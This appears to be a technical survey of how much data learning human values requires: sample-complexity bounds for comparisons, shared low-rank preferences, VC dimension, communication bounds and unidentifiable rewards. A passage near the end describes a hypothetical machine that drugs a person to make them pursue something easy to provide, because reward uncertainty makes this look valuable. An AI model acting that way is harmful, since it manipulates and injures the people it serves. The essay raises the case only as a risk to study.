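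To prove the lower bound, Yao and colleagues construct a large set of imaginary people who each care about k features, with any two of them differing in at least k/2 places. For ten features out of 2,048, a standard result guarantees a set of at least 329 people. The proof then shrinks everyone's weights until their answers are too similar for n comparisons to reliably tell them apart. This step uses Fano's inequality, as Komanduru and Honorio's lower bound did. The squared differences between their rewards are still of order k·ln(d/k)/n, so every method must make errors of about that size for some of these people.

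A learner can attain this rate by trying every set of k features, finding the most likely weights for each, and keeping the set that fits best. For any one set, the error is of order k/n. A union bound over all the sets adds only the logarithm of their number, roughly k·ln(d/k), to the numerator.

No computer could carry out this search for 2,048 features. It would take about 11 trillion years, even checking a million sets per second. The method is mainly useful as a standard for judging faster ones.

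The upper and lower bounds grow in the same way, but their constants are very different. With the constants that Yao and colleagues give, and with rewards that differ by at most 1, about 7 million comparisons are provably enough to reach a squared error of 0.01 in this example, while the lower bound rules out only numbers below 20. The 53 is therefore not a number of comparisons. A constant of 4, as in the one-feature-at-a-time design, would give about 21,000, but the proofs don't show where between 20 and 7 million the true number lies.

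#### A penalty instead of a search

The practical substitute is an *ℓ₁ penalty*. The learner maximises the likelihood as before, but with a fixed penalty subtracted for every unit of weight, positive or negative. A feature gets a nonzero weight only if even a tiny weight improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds, so many weights end up at exactly zero. The calculation can't get stuck at a false optimum, so standard software finds the answer quickly. The method also doesn't require knowing k.

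The penalty on weights has to be large enough that a useless feature can't get a nonzero weight by chance. As the number of features d grows, the best chance fit to the noise improves slightly, so the penalty rises in proportion to √(ln d). It falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, because the noise averages out.

This method's error is of order k·ln d/n, close to the best possible, if the data satisfy a *restricted eigenvalue condition*. Roughly, any change in the weights concentrated on a few features must noticeably change the predicted answers. Suppose every fast car in the comparisons is also loud. A person who dislikes speed will then give the same answers as one who dislikes noise, and the learner can't tell which feature to give the weight to. Its predictions may still be good for cars like those in the comparisons, but they may be wrong for a car that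 is fast and quiet, such as an electric one.

The condition depends on the questions as well as the person, so a designer can help by asking about options that separate the features, though doing this thoroughly is difficult. A simpler and stricter version of the condition requires nearly uncorrelated features, with correlations no larger than about 1/320 for k = 10. Ordinary choices are unlikely to meet this standard because good things often occur together.

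The constants in the error bound also grow very quickly with the Euclidean norm of the feature differences between two options. Yao and colleagues treat this norm as fixed, but the condition requires every feature to vary substantially across the comparisons, so with 2,048 features the norm must sometimes be at least 32. This may be only a weakness of the proof, because a person with few relevant features can still have moderate rewards, but it makes the faster rate less certain when there are many features.

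Without the condition, they prove a weaker guarantee that turns out to be more relevant to Zarncke's argument. The error is at most a constant times

S · √(ln(2d/δ)/n)

where S is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The proof doesn't use k at all. If S is at most 1, a person may care a little about all thousand features, and the number of comparisons still grows only with the logarithm of d. Going from ten features to a thousand again requires 77% more examples, as in Syed and Schapire's bound for demonstrations.

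This is consistent with the lower bound of order d/n, which allows a person to have substantial weights on all the features. If someone's weights add up to a fixed total, only a few can be large, and a learner that ignores the small ones loses little accuracy. High accuracy is harder to reach under the weaker guarantee, because halving the squared error takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many. But if moderate error is acceptable, learning from comparisons can still be feasible when a person has many minor considerations.

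### When people share dimensions

Shared rank reduces the amount to learn most when there are many people and many features. If 10,000 people each have weights on 2,048 features, there are about 20.5 million weights to learn. With a rank of ten, there are only 20,480 numbers in the shared lists and 100,000 mixing proportions. For N people, d features and rank r, the total is (N + d)r, minus r² because remixing the shared lists and adjusting everyone's proportions to match doesn't change anybody's reward. Here that is 120,380 numbers, or about 12 per person.

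Lee and colleagues generalize this structure. They describe each person by a list of characteristics, such as age and education, and learn a table of how each characteristic changes the weight on each feature. If the only characteristic is the person's identity, the table has one row per person, as in the example. They prove that when the table has rank r, the number of comparisons sufficient for good decisions grows with r times the sum of the table's two dimensions, instead of with their product.

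If the characteristics are things like age and education, a newcomer doesn't have to answer any comparisons, because the table already predicts their weights. The drawback is that the model assigns the same values to any two people of the same age and education.

The proof also requires a starting estimate close to the true table. Lee and colleagues suggest getting one from an ordinary maximum likelihood fit when there are enough data. But that fit ignores the shared structure, so getting close enough might take much of the data that the structure was supposed to save. In their simulations, the method started from such a fit and improved on it, but the table had only 20 rows and 29 columns.

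#### Who pays for the shared part

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates what each person must contribute from what the group must learn together. In its model, each person has an ideal point in a space of d dimensions and prefers options closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of r prototypes. The learner must find the prototypes, each person's weights, and a shared measure of distance, since some differences between options matter more than others.

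If N people answer n comparisons each, their bound on the error is of order

√((d² + rd + rN)/(Nn))

where the d² comes from the measure of distance, the rd from the prototypes, and the rN from the mixing weights. Only the last part grows with the number of people. Once there are about d² people, each person needs on the order of r comparisons. With 2,048 features, d² is about 4.2 million.

The next table shows how the burden on each person changes with group size, for d = 2,048 and r = 10. The first results column is Lee and colleagues' count of unknown numbers divided by the number of people, and the second is the numerator in Chen and colleagues' bound divided by the number of people. The actual number of comparisons also depends on the constants and the desired accuracy.

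| People | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 4,225 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 431 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 52 |
| 4.2 million | 10 | 11 |

The two columns differ so much because Lee and colleagues assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, while Chen and colleagues also learn a measure of distance that reflects which differences between options matter. In a group of 10,000 people, nearly all of the comparisons go toward learning this measure, which the whole group shares.

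*LoRe* first learns the base rewards from existing users, then holds them fixed and fits only the r mixing weights for each new user. By the one-bit argument, estimating ten weights to one part in 100 still takes at least 67 comparisons, but this minimum no longer depends on the number of features, 2,048.

The newcomer also inherits any errors in the shared part. Chen and colleagues' bound on the error for newcomers is the sum of two main terms, of order √(r/n) and √((d² + dr²)/N). The first shrinks as the newcomer answers more questions (n), but the second shrinks only as the number of earlier people (N) grows. For 10,000 people the second term is about 21, which is useless because their measure of error can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 440 million people, ignoring constants. The bound only shows how many people would be sufficient, and it is probably very loose, since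 in one of their experiments 20 comparisons per newcomer were enough to match the accuracy for existing users.

The first people to answer supply the comparisons needed to learn the shared dimensions, and their answers also determine what those dimensions are. If the prototypes are a cautious driver and a hurried one, the model can represent any blend of the two, but not a driver who cares only about fuel. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't generalise to newcomers who fall outside the range of the prototypes. More comparisons from such people would only find the blend closest to their preferences.

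### Whether predictions have an elbow

The test in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* depends on the "elbow", the point after which extra comparisons improve predictions only a little. If values have k dimensions, the elbow should come somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons. For k = 10, Zarncke expects it at around 150.

For k = 10, using natural logarithms, k log k is 23 and k² is 100, so 150 lies outside the range unless the formulas omit a constant, which the post doesn't give. The formulas also leave out d, which is justified only if the learner already knows which dimensions to look at. Under sparsity, the relevant quantity is k log(d/k), which is 23 if there are 100 features to choose from, 53 if there are 2,048, and 115 if there are a million.

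A larger problem is that an error proportional to k/n has no point at which improvement suddenly drops off. The error halves whenever the number of comparisons doubles, whether from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. On an ordinary graph, the curve falls steeply and then flattens, which looks like an elbow, but its position depends on the scale of the axes. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line. A person with a thousand relevant features would produce the same curve as a person with ten, stretched out a hundredfold, so diminishing returns alone are no evidence that values have few dimensions.

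One can define an elbow as the point where the error falls below some threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold. If the error after n comparisons is exactly k/n, an elbow at 150 comparisons implies that k is 15 with a threshold of 0.1, but 1.5 with a threshold of 0.01.

The curve can have a real bend near its beginning. With very few answers, a cautious learner does best to stay close to its initial guess, and its predictions start to improve quickly only once it has enough answers to overcome the noise. The bend comes later if there are more dimensions. However, learning speeds up at this bend, whereas it is supposed to slow down at Zarncke's elbow.

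The position of the curve depends on both k and how consistently the person answers. In Yao and colleagues' bounds, the error is proportional to k·ln(d/k) and to the square of the noise level. Ignoring the logarithm, someone with ten relevant features would be as hard to learn from as someone with a thousand if their answers were ten times as noisy. An experimenter could separate the two effects by asking some of the questions twice, since people who often contradict themselves must be answering noisily.

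Asking a person the same questions repeatedly would also show how accurate predictions can get. If a person makes a choice 60% of the time, nobody can predict it with more than 60% accuracy, so the accuracy curve has to level off. If it levels off below the limit set by the person's own consistency, the learner's model is missing something. An early plateau could then mean that the person cares about things that aren't on the list of features, which is nearly the opposite of Zarncke's interpretation.

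If people could report their rewards as exact numbers, the curve of error against number of reports would have a sharp elbow. With ten known features, ten suitable reports give ten equations in ten unknowns, so the tenth report would remove all remaining error. Comparisons give only noisy one-bit answers, so the error falls gradually instead.

#### Varying the number of dimensions

A better test would fit models with one, two, three or more dimensions to the same comparisons, and find the point at which an extra dimension stops improving predictions of answers left out of the fitting. One commenter under Zarncke's post imagined something similar, a principal component analysis of how people rate actions. The commenter guessed that fewer than ten components, each a combination of features, would account for most of the variation in the ratings. In either analysis, a point after which extra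 dimensions add little would be direct evidence about how many are needed.

Lee and colleagues try a formal method for choosing the rank, which is the number of dimensions that people share. They score each possible rank by how well the model fits, minus a penalty for the number of free parameters. In their simulation, going from rank three to rank four adds 42 parameters, so the fourth dimension has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the added penalty. The true rank was three, and the method found it reliably once there were enough comparisons. The method works only with data from many people.

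Unlike the simulation, human values may have no true rank to find. If people have a few strong concerns and a long tail of weaker ones, more data will keep revealing further dimensions. The ℓ₁ penalty falls as the data grow, so weaker features can enter the model. When Yao and colleagues increased the number of comparisons of language-model answers from 800 to 3,200, the share of features with nonzero weights rose from about 4.5% to 7.5%. An experimenter should therefore repeat the test with increasingly large samples to check whether the estimated number of dimensions stabilizes.

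The choice of questions also limits what can be learned. Yao and colleagues' lower bound depends on the number of independent ways the options in the data differ, not on the total number of features. If a set of moral dilemmas varies only the number of people who die and their ages, the answers can reveal only the weights on those two features, even if respondents care about hundreds of others.

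## Proofs that some preferences are too rich or too many to learn

The lower bounds for comparisons are manageable because they assume the reward is a weighted sum of features. Without that assumption, a learner may have to ask about nearly every situation. Suppose a person finds each of a million situations either acceptable or unacceptable, and knowing one verdict doesn't help predict any other. A learner that has asked about half of the situations can only guess at the rest, so it gets about a quarter of all the verdicts wrong. To get only 5% wrong, it has to ask about 900,000 situations.

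A short list of features doesn't make values learnable unless something also limits how the reward depends on them. If the number of features, d, is 20 and each is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the road is wet or whether a child is nearby, they combine in 1,048,576 ways. The learner has to find only twenty weights if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, but over a million values if every combination has its own.

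Real values are probably less arbitrary than this, since people tend to judge similar situations similarly. A learner can then estimate the value of a new situation from similar examples, but it needs examples near every situation that might come up. If that means covering every combination of ten levels per feature, three features require 1,000 examples and ten features require 10 billion. For values that are smooth but otherwise unrestricted, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features, much faster than in Zarncke's formula. It therefore matters more that values have few dimensions, and even ten channels could be too many.

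### VC dimension

The *VC dimension* (short for Vapnik–Chervonenkis) is learning theory's standard measure of how flexible a class of possible preferences is. It is the size of the largest set of questions for which every combination of answers fits some preference in the class. Suppose each driver has an ideal distance to the car ahead and always prefers whichever of two distances is closer to it. Between 20 and 40 metres, a driver might choose either, depending on whether the ideal is below or above 30. But no driver would prefer both 20 and 60 metres to 40, because the ideal would have to be both below 30 and above 50. Any two questions about distance have some combination of answers that no single ideal fits, so the VC dimension for these drivers is 1.

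A seemingly small change makes the VC dimension infinite. Suppose drivers still like a distance less the further it is from their ideal in either direction, but being too close may bother them more or less than being too far, by any amount. A driver with an ideal of 40 metres could score the distances 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 as 1, 2, 4, 3 and 0. This driver prefers 20 to 60 but 50 to 30, and other drivers could give any other combination of answers to those two questions. We can keep adding pairs, each nested inside the last, and every combination of answers will still be possible. In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) give such single-peaked preferences as an example of a finite VC dimension, but they overlook nested pairs in their short argument. Their theorems don't rely on the example.

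When drivers prefer whichever distance is closer to their ideal, a hundred questions can produce at most 101 different sets of answers, because the hundred midpoints divide the possible ideals into 101 intervals. The learner soon has little left to guess. When the two sides of the ideal can matter differently, there are lists of 200 questions for which every set of answers is possible, so a learner that has heard 100 of the answers still knows nothing about the other 100. Such lists also exist for 200 million questions or any other number, so the problem is like that of the unrelated situations, but with no limit on how many there are.

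Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and Basu and Echenique apply the theorem to preferences. *Learnable* here means that, for any required accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough for every preference in the class and every way of selecting the questions. If people answer reliably, that number grows in proportion to

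(V + ln(1/δ))/ε

where V is the VC dimension, ε is the share of new choices that the learner may predict wrongly, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With ε and δ both at 5%, and ignoring constants, the formula gives about 80 comparisons for V = 1 and about 20,000 for V = 1,000.

### Which theories of choice are learnable

Basu and Echenique work out the VC dimension of three economic theories of choice under uncertainty. Someone choosing between two routes, for example, may not know whether the weather will be dry, rainy or snowy. According to *expected utility* theory, the person gives each state a probability and picks the route with the higher average payoff. The average is a sum weighted by these probabilities, so the VC dimension equals the number of states.

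People don't always choose this way. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single assignment of probabilities explains this, because red and black would both need a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and the two must add up to one. Economists developed more flexible theories that allow such choices.

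In *Choquet expected utility*, every set of states has its own weight, and the weight of "rain or snow" need not be the sum of the weights of rain and snow. For ten states the VC dimension is between 252 and 1,025, and for twenty it is between about 185,000 and 1.05 million. Such preferences can be learned in principle, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of states.

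In *max–min expected utility*, the person considers a collection of probability assignments possible and judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them. The VC dimension is 2 if there are two states and infinite if there are three or more. Each assignment of probabilities to three states is a point in a triangle, and the collection can be any convex shape inside it. A choice between a risky route and a sure payoff shows whether the shape extends past a particular line. If many lines each cut a small piece off the same circle, and the pieces don't overlap, the shape can extend into any selection of the pieces and stay out of the rest, so the answer to one choice doesn't restrict the answers to the others. With two states, the triangle becomes a line segment and the shape an interval, which has two ends. Basu and Echenique point out that limiting the number of corners of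 the shape also makes the VC dimension finite.

Other kinds of caution are easier to learn. Nunez and Schneider (2024), in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension and Learnability of the Hurwicz Decision Criterion*, prove that it is possible to learn the preferences of people who judge an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes.

### Dimensions and detail

Preferences with few parameters are not always learnable. Basu and Echenique warn that some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension. For example, the parameter's binary digits can give the answers to an endless list of yes-or-no questions, so that a person with the parameter 0.1011… answers yes, no, yes, yes to the first four.

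Limiting how detailed preferences can be always limits their VC dimension. If b bits are enough to describe any preference in a class, the class has a VC dimension of at most b, because it takes 2ⱽ different preferences to give every combination of answers to V questions. For ten weights with 100 possible values each, the VC dimension is at most 66, however complicated the formula that turns the weights into choices, as long as the learner knows the formula. The 1,000 bytes in Yudkowsky's example are 8,000 bits, so the VC dimension is at most 8,000, which corresponds to on the order of 160,000 comparisons for 5% error.

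This supports Zarncke's premise about low-bandwidth channels more than the claim about few dimensions. It also suggests that human values can't be unlearnable in the strict sense, because a finite brain can hold only finitely many sets of preferences. Learning them could still take far too many examples, and searching for the description that fits the answers could take an impractical amount of computing.

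Preferences can also depend on many features but have few free parameters. Suppose someone compares streams of 360 monthly payments. If each month can have its own weight, a theorem in *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) implies that the VC dimension is between 359 and 361. But if each month's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous month's, that fraction determines all the weights. The answer to any one comparison can change at no more than 359 values of the fraction, so thirteen comparisons can produce at most 4,668 different sets of answers, ignoring ties. A VC dimension of 13 would require all 8,192 possible sets, so the VC dimension is at most 12.

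Preferences with an infinite VC dimension are "unlearnable" only in the sense that nobody can say in advance how many choices will be enough for everyone. A hundred questions might be enough to predict one person well, while a learner still predicts someone else badly after a million. Basu and Echenique write that an analyst can't learn max–min preferences however many choices the person makes. But *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions on the preferences and the questions, a simple method converges on the true preference whatever the VC dimension. The method is to pick the preference that contradicts the fewest recorded choices.

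### Predicting what people buy

In 2006, Beigman and Vohra studied whether a learner can predict what a shopper will buy at new prices from the shopper's past purchases. They proved that no finite number of purchases is enough in general if the only assumption is that the shopper never minds having more of something. Their proof uses the *fat-shattering dimension*, a counterpart of the VC dimension for predictions that are quantities instead of yes-or-no answers. The problem becomes learnable if there is a limit on how sharply purchases can respond to small changes in the shopper's circumstances.

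Stronger restrictions on preferences reduce the number of examples needed. In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) assume that each unit of a good is worth the same to the shopper. For d goods and an error rate of ε, the number of purchases needed is then of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better. At 5% error, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 200 purchases for ten goods and 20,000 for a thousand. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth also allow each further unit of a good to be worth less than the last, and the number of purchases still grows only polynomially.

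Both results require the value of each good to be independent of the others. They don't cover a shopper who wants butter only when there is bread. Allowing every good to interact with every other would bring back the problem of the million combinations.

Few such results exist for more realistic theories. According to *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), economists know the VC dimension of very few of their models.

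### Agreeing on many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) presents the most direct argument that human values are too numerous to learn. It treats alignment as a conversation between N agents, some human and some artificial. There are M objectives, such as honesty, privacy and harmlessness, and each gives every state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and evidence about which state they are in.

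A car and its owner might discuss how safe a route is. The owner has seen ice on the road, while the car has a traffic report. The car announces an expected safety score of 0.7, and the owner answers with 0.4. Each then revises its beliefs based on the other's score and announces a new score. They agree once their expected scores differ by at most ε, with high probability, on every objective.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case the number of bits the agents must exchange grows at least in proportion to

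M N² log(1/ε)

The agents need at least this much communication, however much computing power they have and however they communicate. Ignoring constants, a single pair of agents with ε = 0.01 needs about 66 bits for ten objectives and 6,600 for a thousand. These are almost the same numbers that the counting argument for comparisons gave for ten and a thousand weights.

Growth in proportion to M, the number of objectives, is hardly a barrier by itself. The growth is exponential only if M grows exponentially, as in Nayebi's example, which has a separate objective for every state. If twenty yes-or-no facts describe the state, there are about a million objectives, and with 300 facts there are more objectives than atoms in the observable universe. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", but the theorem doesn't show that human values require so many objectives.

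In a post about the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi defends the comparison by noting that people may agree about some states and disagree about others. But that pattern doesn't require a separate objective for each state. If two drivers weigh speed and safety differently, that single difference explains why they agree on an empty road but disagree in heavy traffic.

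#### Whether an objective is a feature

The proof in an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), builds the M objectives as non-overlapping copies of one problem, so agreeing on one never helps with another. But features usually do overlap, because a single drive provides information about speed, distance and lane at once.

A weighted sum of a thousand features can also count as one objective if the agents only need to agree on the total, but it counts as a thousand if they must agree on every term. Agreeing on the total is enough for many purposes. The distinction resembles the one between matching a driver's performance and recovering the weights the driver gives to each feature.

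The factor N² comes from summing over pairs of agents. In the post, Nayebi calls M the more fundamental bottleneck because AI systems only have to agree with people, not each other, which would reduce N² to N.

The model also differs from value learning in that its agents score the states the same way and are uncertain about which state is true. It can describe a machine that doesn't know what its owner wants only if the state includes those wants. Representing them with ten weights that each have 100 possible values produces 10²⁰ states.

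In another of Nayebi's lower bounds, the number of bits the agents must exchange grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of states, which would be impractical for 10²⁰ states. This bound applies when each message changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first reconcile their starting beliefs by a particular method. But 67 reliable comparisons could be enough to identify the ten weights if the questions are well chosen. The two results are compatible because Nayebi's bound assumes this style of communication and beliefs chosen to make it slow.

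Agents with limited computing power face a further difficulty in Nayebi's model because they estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. If one agent gives a hazard a probability of one in a million, another needs about a million samples to discover this. Nayebi constructs a case in which the probability shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, such an improbable event hardly affects the expected score. The example is therefore better evidence that rare hazards are hard to find than that values are hard to learn.

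Nayebi also calculates that two agents imitating perfect reasoners could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe to agree on one objective, even with very loose tolerances. As with the 20 billion demonstrations, this number is sufficient, but a smaller one might also be enough.

#### Keeping the list short

The paper recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating testing on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. In the post, Nayebi expects that the set will often be small. For example, a coding assistant mainly has to write complete, working and well-documented code. For more general use, Nayebi proposes *corrigibility*, meaning that a system lets people correct it and switch it off. This requires four safety objectives, ranked in strict order above a fifth for the task itself.

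The fifth objective could still be very complicated. If the task is to run someone's household, this objective includes most of what that person cares about at home, so a small M doesn't guarantee that there is little to learn. The ranking is meant to make the system safe even if it gets the fifth objective wrong.

One commenter under the post doubted that a large M is a problem in practice, because a language model might learn most of what it needs to know about human values during *pretraining*, its initial training on huge amounts of text, and would then only need a pointer to that knowledge. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the bits come from, because the model must resolve the same ambiguity during pretraining. The commenter answered that pretraining supplies about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the model can store, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. Both are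 right. The theorem bounds the total number of bits, but whether learning is feasible depends on how many of them people have to supply by answering questions.

### Many values in one language model

The position paper *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* makes a claim similar to Nayebi's about training language models on human feedback. It argues that no system trained this way can simultaneously represent diverse values closely, withstand manipulation and changed circumstances, and keep the data and computing it needs within polynomial limits. This is a much stronger requirement than learning many values, because the system must also be robust.

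*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* reaches a milder conclusion, that a wide range of values is harder to learn. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The paper tracks how clearly the model separates the two answers in each training pair over a limited number of training steps. From this it derives an upper limit on the error for new pairs, which depends on the number of examples and on how diverse the values are. An upper limit on error can't show that learning diverse values is impossible.

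For a rough estimate of how the number of examples might grow, suppose each of M values needs its own examples, and the chance of failing to learn a value falls exponentially with the number of its examples. By the union bound, keeping the total risk of failure at 5% requires a number of examples per value proportional to ln(M/0.05). Going from ten values to a thousand then multiplies the examples per value by about 1.9 and the total by about 187. This is close to Zarncke's factor of 200, but it depends on the assumption that every value needs separate examples. The factor would be smaller if examples of one value also taught the model about others.

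## Failures that more data does not repair

The bounds on the number of examples assume that the learner knows how a person's choices depend on their values. Most also assume that the learner's list of features includes everything the person cares about. If either assumption is false, the learner can collect unlimited examples and still learn the wrong values, even if the person cares about only one or two things.

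### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

Suppose only one feature of driving matters, the room a driver leaves to the car ahead, so k = 1. A driver always leaves plenty of room, presumably because they like it. But a driver who hated room and always picked the worst option by their own standard would drive exactly the same way.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behaviour into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) fits a person if p(R) is the policy the person follows. Whenever (p, R) fits, the opposite reward −R also fits when paired with a planner that turns −R into the policy p(R). Every possible reward fits with some planner, because one planner ignores the reward and produces the observed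 behaviour.

| Planner | Weight on room | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | +1 | leaves plenty of room |
| Picks the worst option | −1 | leaves plenty of room |
| Leaves plenty of room whatever the reward | any number | leaves plenty of room |

Watching the driver on other roads doesn't help the learner choose between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and all the explanations still fit.

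It doesn't help if the driver sometimes makes mistakes, either. Suppose the driver chooses between a gap that scores 0.8 and one that scores 0.2, and picks the larger gap 75% of the time. We can add a number β for the driver's consistency to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the probability of picking the larger gap is 1/(1 + e^(−0.6βw)), where w is the weight on room. The product βw must be about 1.83. A weight of 1.83 with β = 1 fits, and so does a weight of 0.92 with β = 2. A weight of −1.83 with β = −1 fits equally well, but describes a driver who dislikes room and usually picks the option they like less. A million more answers would make the estimate of βw more precise but would not separate β from w.

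If the machine has the wrong sign for β, it pursues the opposite of what the person wants. An error in the size of β does little harm because, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it only rescales the reward.

Compromising doesn't protect a machine from large regret, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that however a machine acts without knowing the reward, its regret will be at least half the maximum under some possible reward. A car that doesn't know whether its owner likes or dislikes room could leave plenty of room half of the time, but it would then have half the maximum regret in either case.

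#### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler explanations, as measured by the length of the shortest program, does not rule out the strange ones. A program that describes a fitting pair also determines the person's behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward produces that behaviour. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One treats everything the person does as a fixed habit and sets the reward to zero. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.

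A sensible account has to include details such as which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right planner, or model of how people turn values into choices, would have to reproduce such details. Simplicity also can't settle whether a person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it, because a program that picks the worst option is about as short as one that picks the best.

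Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex. Their main reason is that people disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, about what is rational. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, notes that the proof doesn't clearly carry over to the ways machine learning favours simple models, though he finds it suggestive.

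### Assumptions that settle the sign

For the driver with one feature, it is enough to add the assumption that the driver gets what they want more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

A long exchange under Armstrong's post concerned how many such assumptions a learner needs. One commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich. Under the absurd rewards, the commenter either wanted to be stabbed or didn't care. The commenter thought a few obvious tests like this would remove most of the harmful rewards. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward is easy to reject, but replied that a great many others remain, and that adding enough examples amounts to writing the right reward by hand. He also said that nobody had yet spelled out the natural assumptions in enough detail to make the method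 work.

Suppose a person's values depend on k features, and their choices reflect the sum of a true weight and a separate bias on each one. Unlimited data can determine the k sums, but the learner needs 2k numbers, so k remain unknown. If values have few dimensions, the learner needs fewer outside assumptions, but it still can't get them from behaviour.

#### Assuming near-rationality

Most methods assume that people choose well apart from random errors. This assumption lets a method distinguish what people want from what they want to avoid, but it also turns every systematic mistake into a value. A driver who tailgates out of habit will seem to want a short gap, and more recordings of that driver would only strengthen this wrong conclusion. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of decisions is wrong, the method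 still finds a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

Better models of people's mistakes can help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier methods that allow for impatience or a dislike of risk. It also cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced those errors. Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data, but Skalse and Abate report significant practical difficulties.

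*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops another common assumption, that a person's policy stays the same over time. But inferring what people want from how their behavior changes also relies on an assumption, that practice makes them better at getting it. Without that assumption, a novice driver who gradually leaves more room could either want room and be getting better at leaving it, or hate room and be getting worse at avoiding it.

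#### Asking people

The driver could say, "I like to leave room." This settles the sign if the learner assumes people mean what they say, and such statements can also reveal habits the driver regrets. But a statement is also behaviour, and a planner that picks the worst option could produce it too. People's statements about their own values are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change people's answers, and that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

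Assuming that people answer sincerely still seems much safer than assuming that all their behaviour is rational, at least for simple questions. Someone who tailgates every day may be able to say that they would rather not tailgate.

#### Looking at how a person decides

In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house and can call or fold. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites. If we could inspect her reasoning, we could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and therefore which reward she had. But this requires knowing which parts of her brain represent the cards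 and which represent Bob, and assigning those labels is itself an interpretation.

A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that people manage to understand one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions beyond simplicity. This makes the problem look less hopeless, since a machine could adopt the same assumptions if somebody could identify them. However, another commenter thought that people mainly understand others who are similar to themselves.

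#### When the machine can change the person

The ambiguity becomes more dangerous when a machine can influence the person it learns from. Suppose leaving someone alone is worth 1 to them. The machine could instead drug them so that they eagerly pursue something very easy to provide. Drugging them is worth 100 if their drugged behaviour expresses what they really want, and nothing otherwise. A machine that gives the first possibility a 2% chance will calculate an expected value of 2 for the drug and choose it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can happen even when the machine assigns a very low probability to the interpretation that favours drugging.

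### Different rewards for the same rational choices

Even when the learner is right about the planner, some rewards remain indistinguishable with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

*Potential shaping* assigns every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. A driver might gain a bonus for entering the right lane and lose it on leaving. Over a whole drive, the discounted Φ terms cancel except the first, so the total reward changes by −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for all drives from the same starting point, so it can't affect any choice.

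In *redistribution*, the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action change but their average stays the same. Suppose a mountain route ends on a clear road half the time and on ice the other half. One driver gets a reward of 1 in both cases, while another gets 3 on a clear road and −1 on ice. Both value the route at 1 on average, so they choose it equally often. This happens even though only two features matter.

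The kind of data determines what remains unresolved. In the following table, "random errors" means that better options are more likely to be chosen, with probabilities given by an exact formula, such as the one in the Bradley–Terry model, and a known level of consistency.

| Unlimited data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfectly rational person | any change that keeps the same best actions |
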